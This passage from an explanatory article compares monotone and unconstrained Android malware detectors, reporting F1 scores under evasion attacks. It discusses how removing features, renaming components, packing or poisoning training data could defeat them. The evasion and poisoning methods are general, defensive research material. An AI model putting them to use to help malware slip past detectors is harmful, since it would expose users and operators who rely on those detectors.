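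The text encoder seems to contribute less to this accuracy than max pooling. With the usual 10,000 strings and no encoder, a monotone max-pooling detector had an F1 of 36.9%, almost three times that of the constrained DeepDrebin, although the training method also differed. With 100,000 strings, still without the encoder, it reached 40.5%, better than MalSets. The encoder's clearest benefit was to make the monotone detector's confidence a better guide to which verdicts were wrong.

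A larger vocabulary helps monotone detectors because a benign app is then less likely to contain every feature the detector can detect in a malicious one. When a benign app does contain them all, as with the messaging app, the detector cannot flag the malicious app without also flagging the benign one. Herzog and colleagues found that this affected 32% of malware when the vocabulary had 10,000 strings, 14% when it had 100,000 and 3% when it included all strings.

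Whether an operator should accept the lower F1 depends on how many attackers there are and what happens to their samples. The next table gives the F1 of the unconstrained version of MalSets. MalSets itself scores 38.4% under the conditions in every row.

| Attack on the unconstrained version | F1 |
|---|---|
| none | 48.1% |
| blind | 29.2% |
| informed random | 25.7% |
| EvadeDroid | 17.6% |
| white-box | 2.3% |
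| white-box, with altered samples entering monthly retraining | 36.7% |
| the same, but the attacker tries to avoid being labelled | 30.3% |

These figures assume that every malicious app uses the attack. By rough interpolation, MalSets becomes the better choice once about a quarter of malware uses the white-box attack, or about half uses the blind one. If the attacker keeps using the same code fragments, retraining narrows the unconstrained version's deficit under attack to 1.7 points, and that version is 9.7 points ahead when there is no attack. MalSets, however, needs no examples of the attack. Herzog and colleagues didn't test a combination of the two versions like the one Incer and colleagues built.

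### Removing features

Monotonicity does not protect against an attacker who removes evidence. If the attacker in the three-feature example could disguise the call that sends texts, the largest value in the first channel would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 and the score from 2.4 to 1.2, well below the threshold. Max pooling may make this easier, because each channel takes its value from a single string and the app may have no other string with a similar value. Herzog and colleagues did not test removal or disguise, and they describe removing malicious features without breaking the malware as an open problem.

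Some strings are easy to remove, however. Moving a server to a new network address or renaming a component removes one string and adds another. Incer and colleagues dropped network addresses for this reason, but MalSets reads every string the extractor produces, including addresses and component names. If such a string sets the highest value in an important channel, changing it could lower the score, and the proof doesn't apply. The text encoder might limit the damage if the new string resembles the old one, but nobody has measured this. A monotone detector that used only strings the malware needs would be safer, though it would have fewer strings to work with.

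Packing removes far more features at once, because it hides most of a program's contents from any detector that doesn't run the program. Fleshman and colleagues left packing out of their study and suggested applying monotone detectors to a program's observed behaviour as well.

### Poisoned training data and a single test collection

A monotone detector can also learn the wrong weights. Polygraph's naive Bayes learner was monotone, and the correlated outlier attack could still make it miss every worm. For MalSets, Herzog and colleagues suggest that an attacker could add malicious features to benign apps that enter the training data. If enough harmless apps contained T, for example, the detector would learn to give it little importance even with every label correct, and malware that relied on T would score lower without being modified. Incer and colleagues assumed that attackers had not influenced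 their training data.

The measured loss in detection performance from monotonicity may not carry over to other settings. All the MalSets results come from one collection of Google Play apps, in which an app counted as malware if at least two antivirus products flagged it. Herzog and colleagues chose it because they consider it the least biased public collection and know of no comparable one for other app markets. The monotone design suits DREBIN because DREBIN extracts only sets of strings from an Android app. Detectors for Windows programs also use proportions and other measurements that can fall when content is added to a program. A monotone version would have to drop or redefine these measurements, and any detection lost by doing so would add to the loss from monotonicity.
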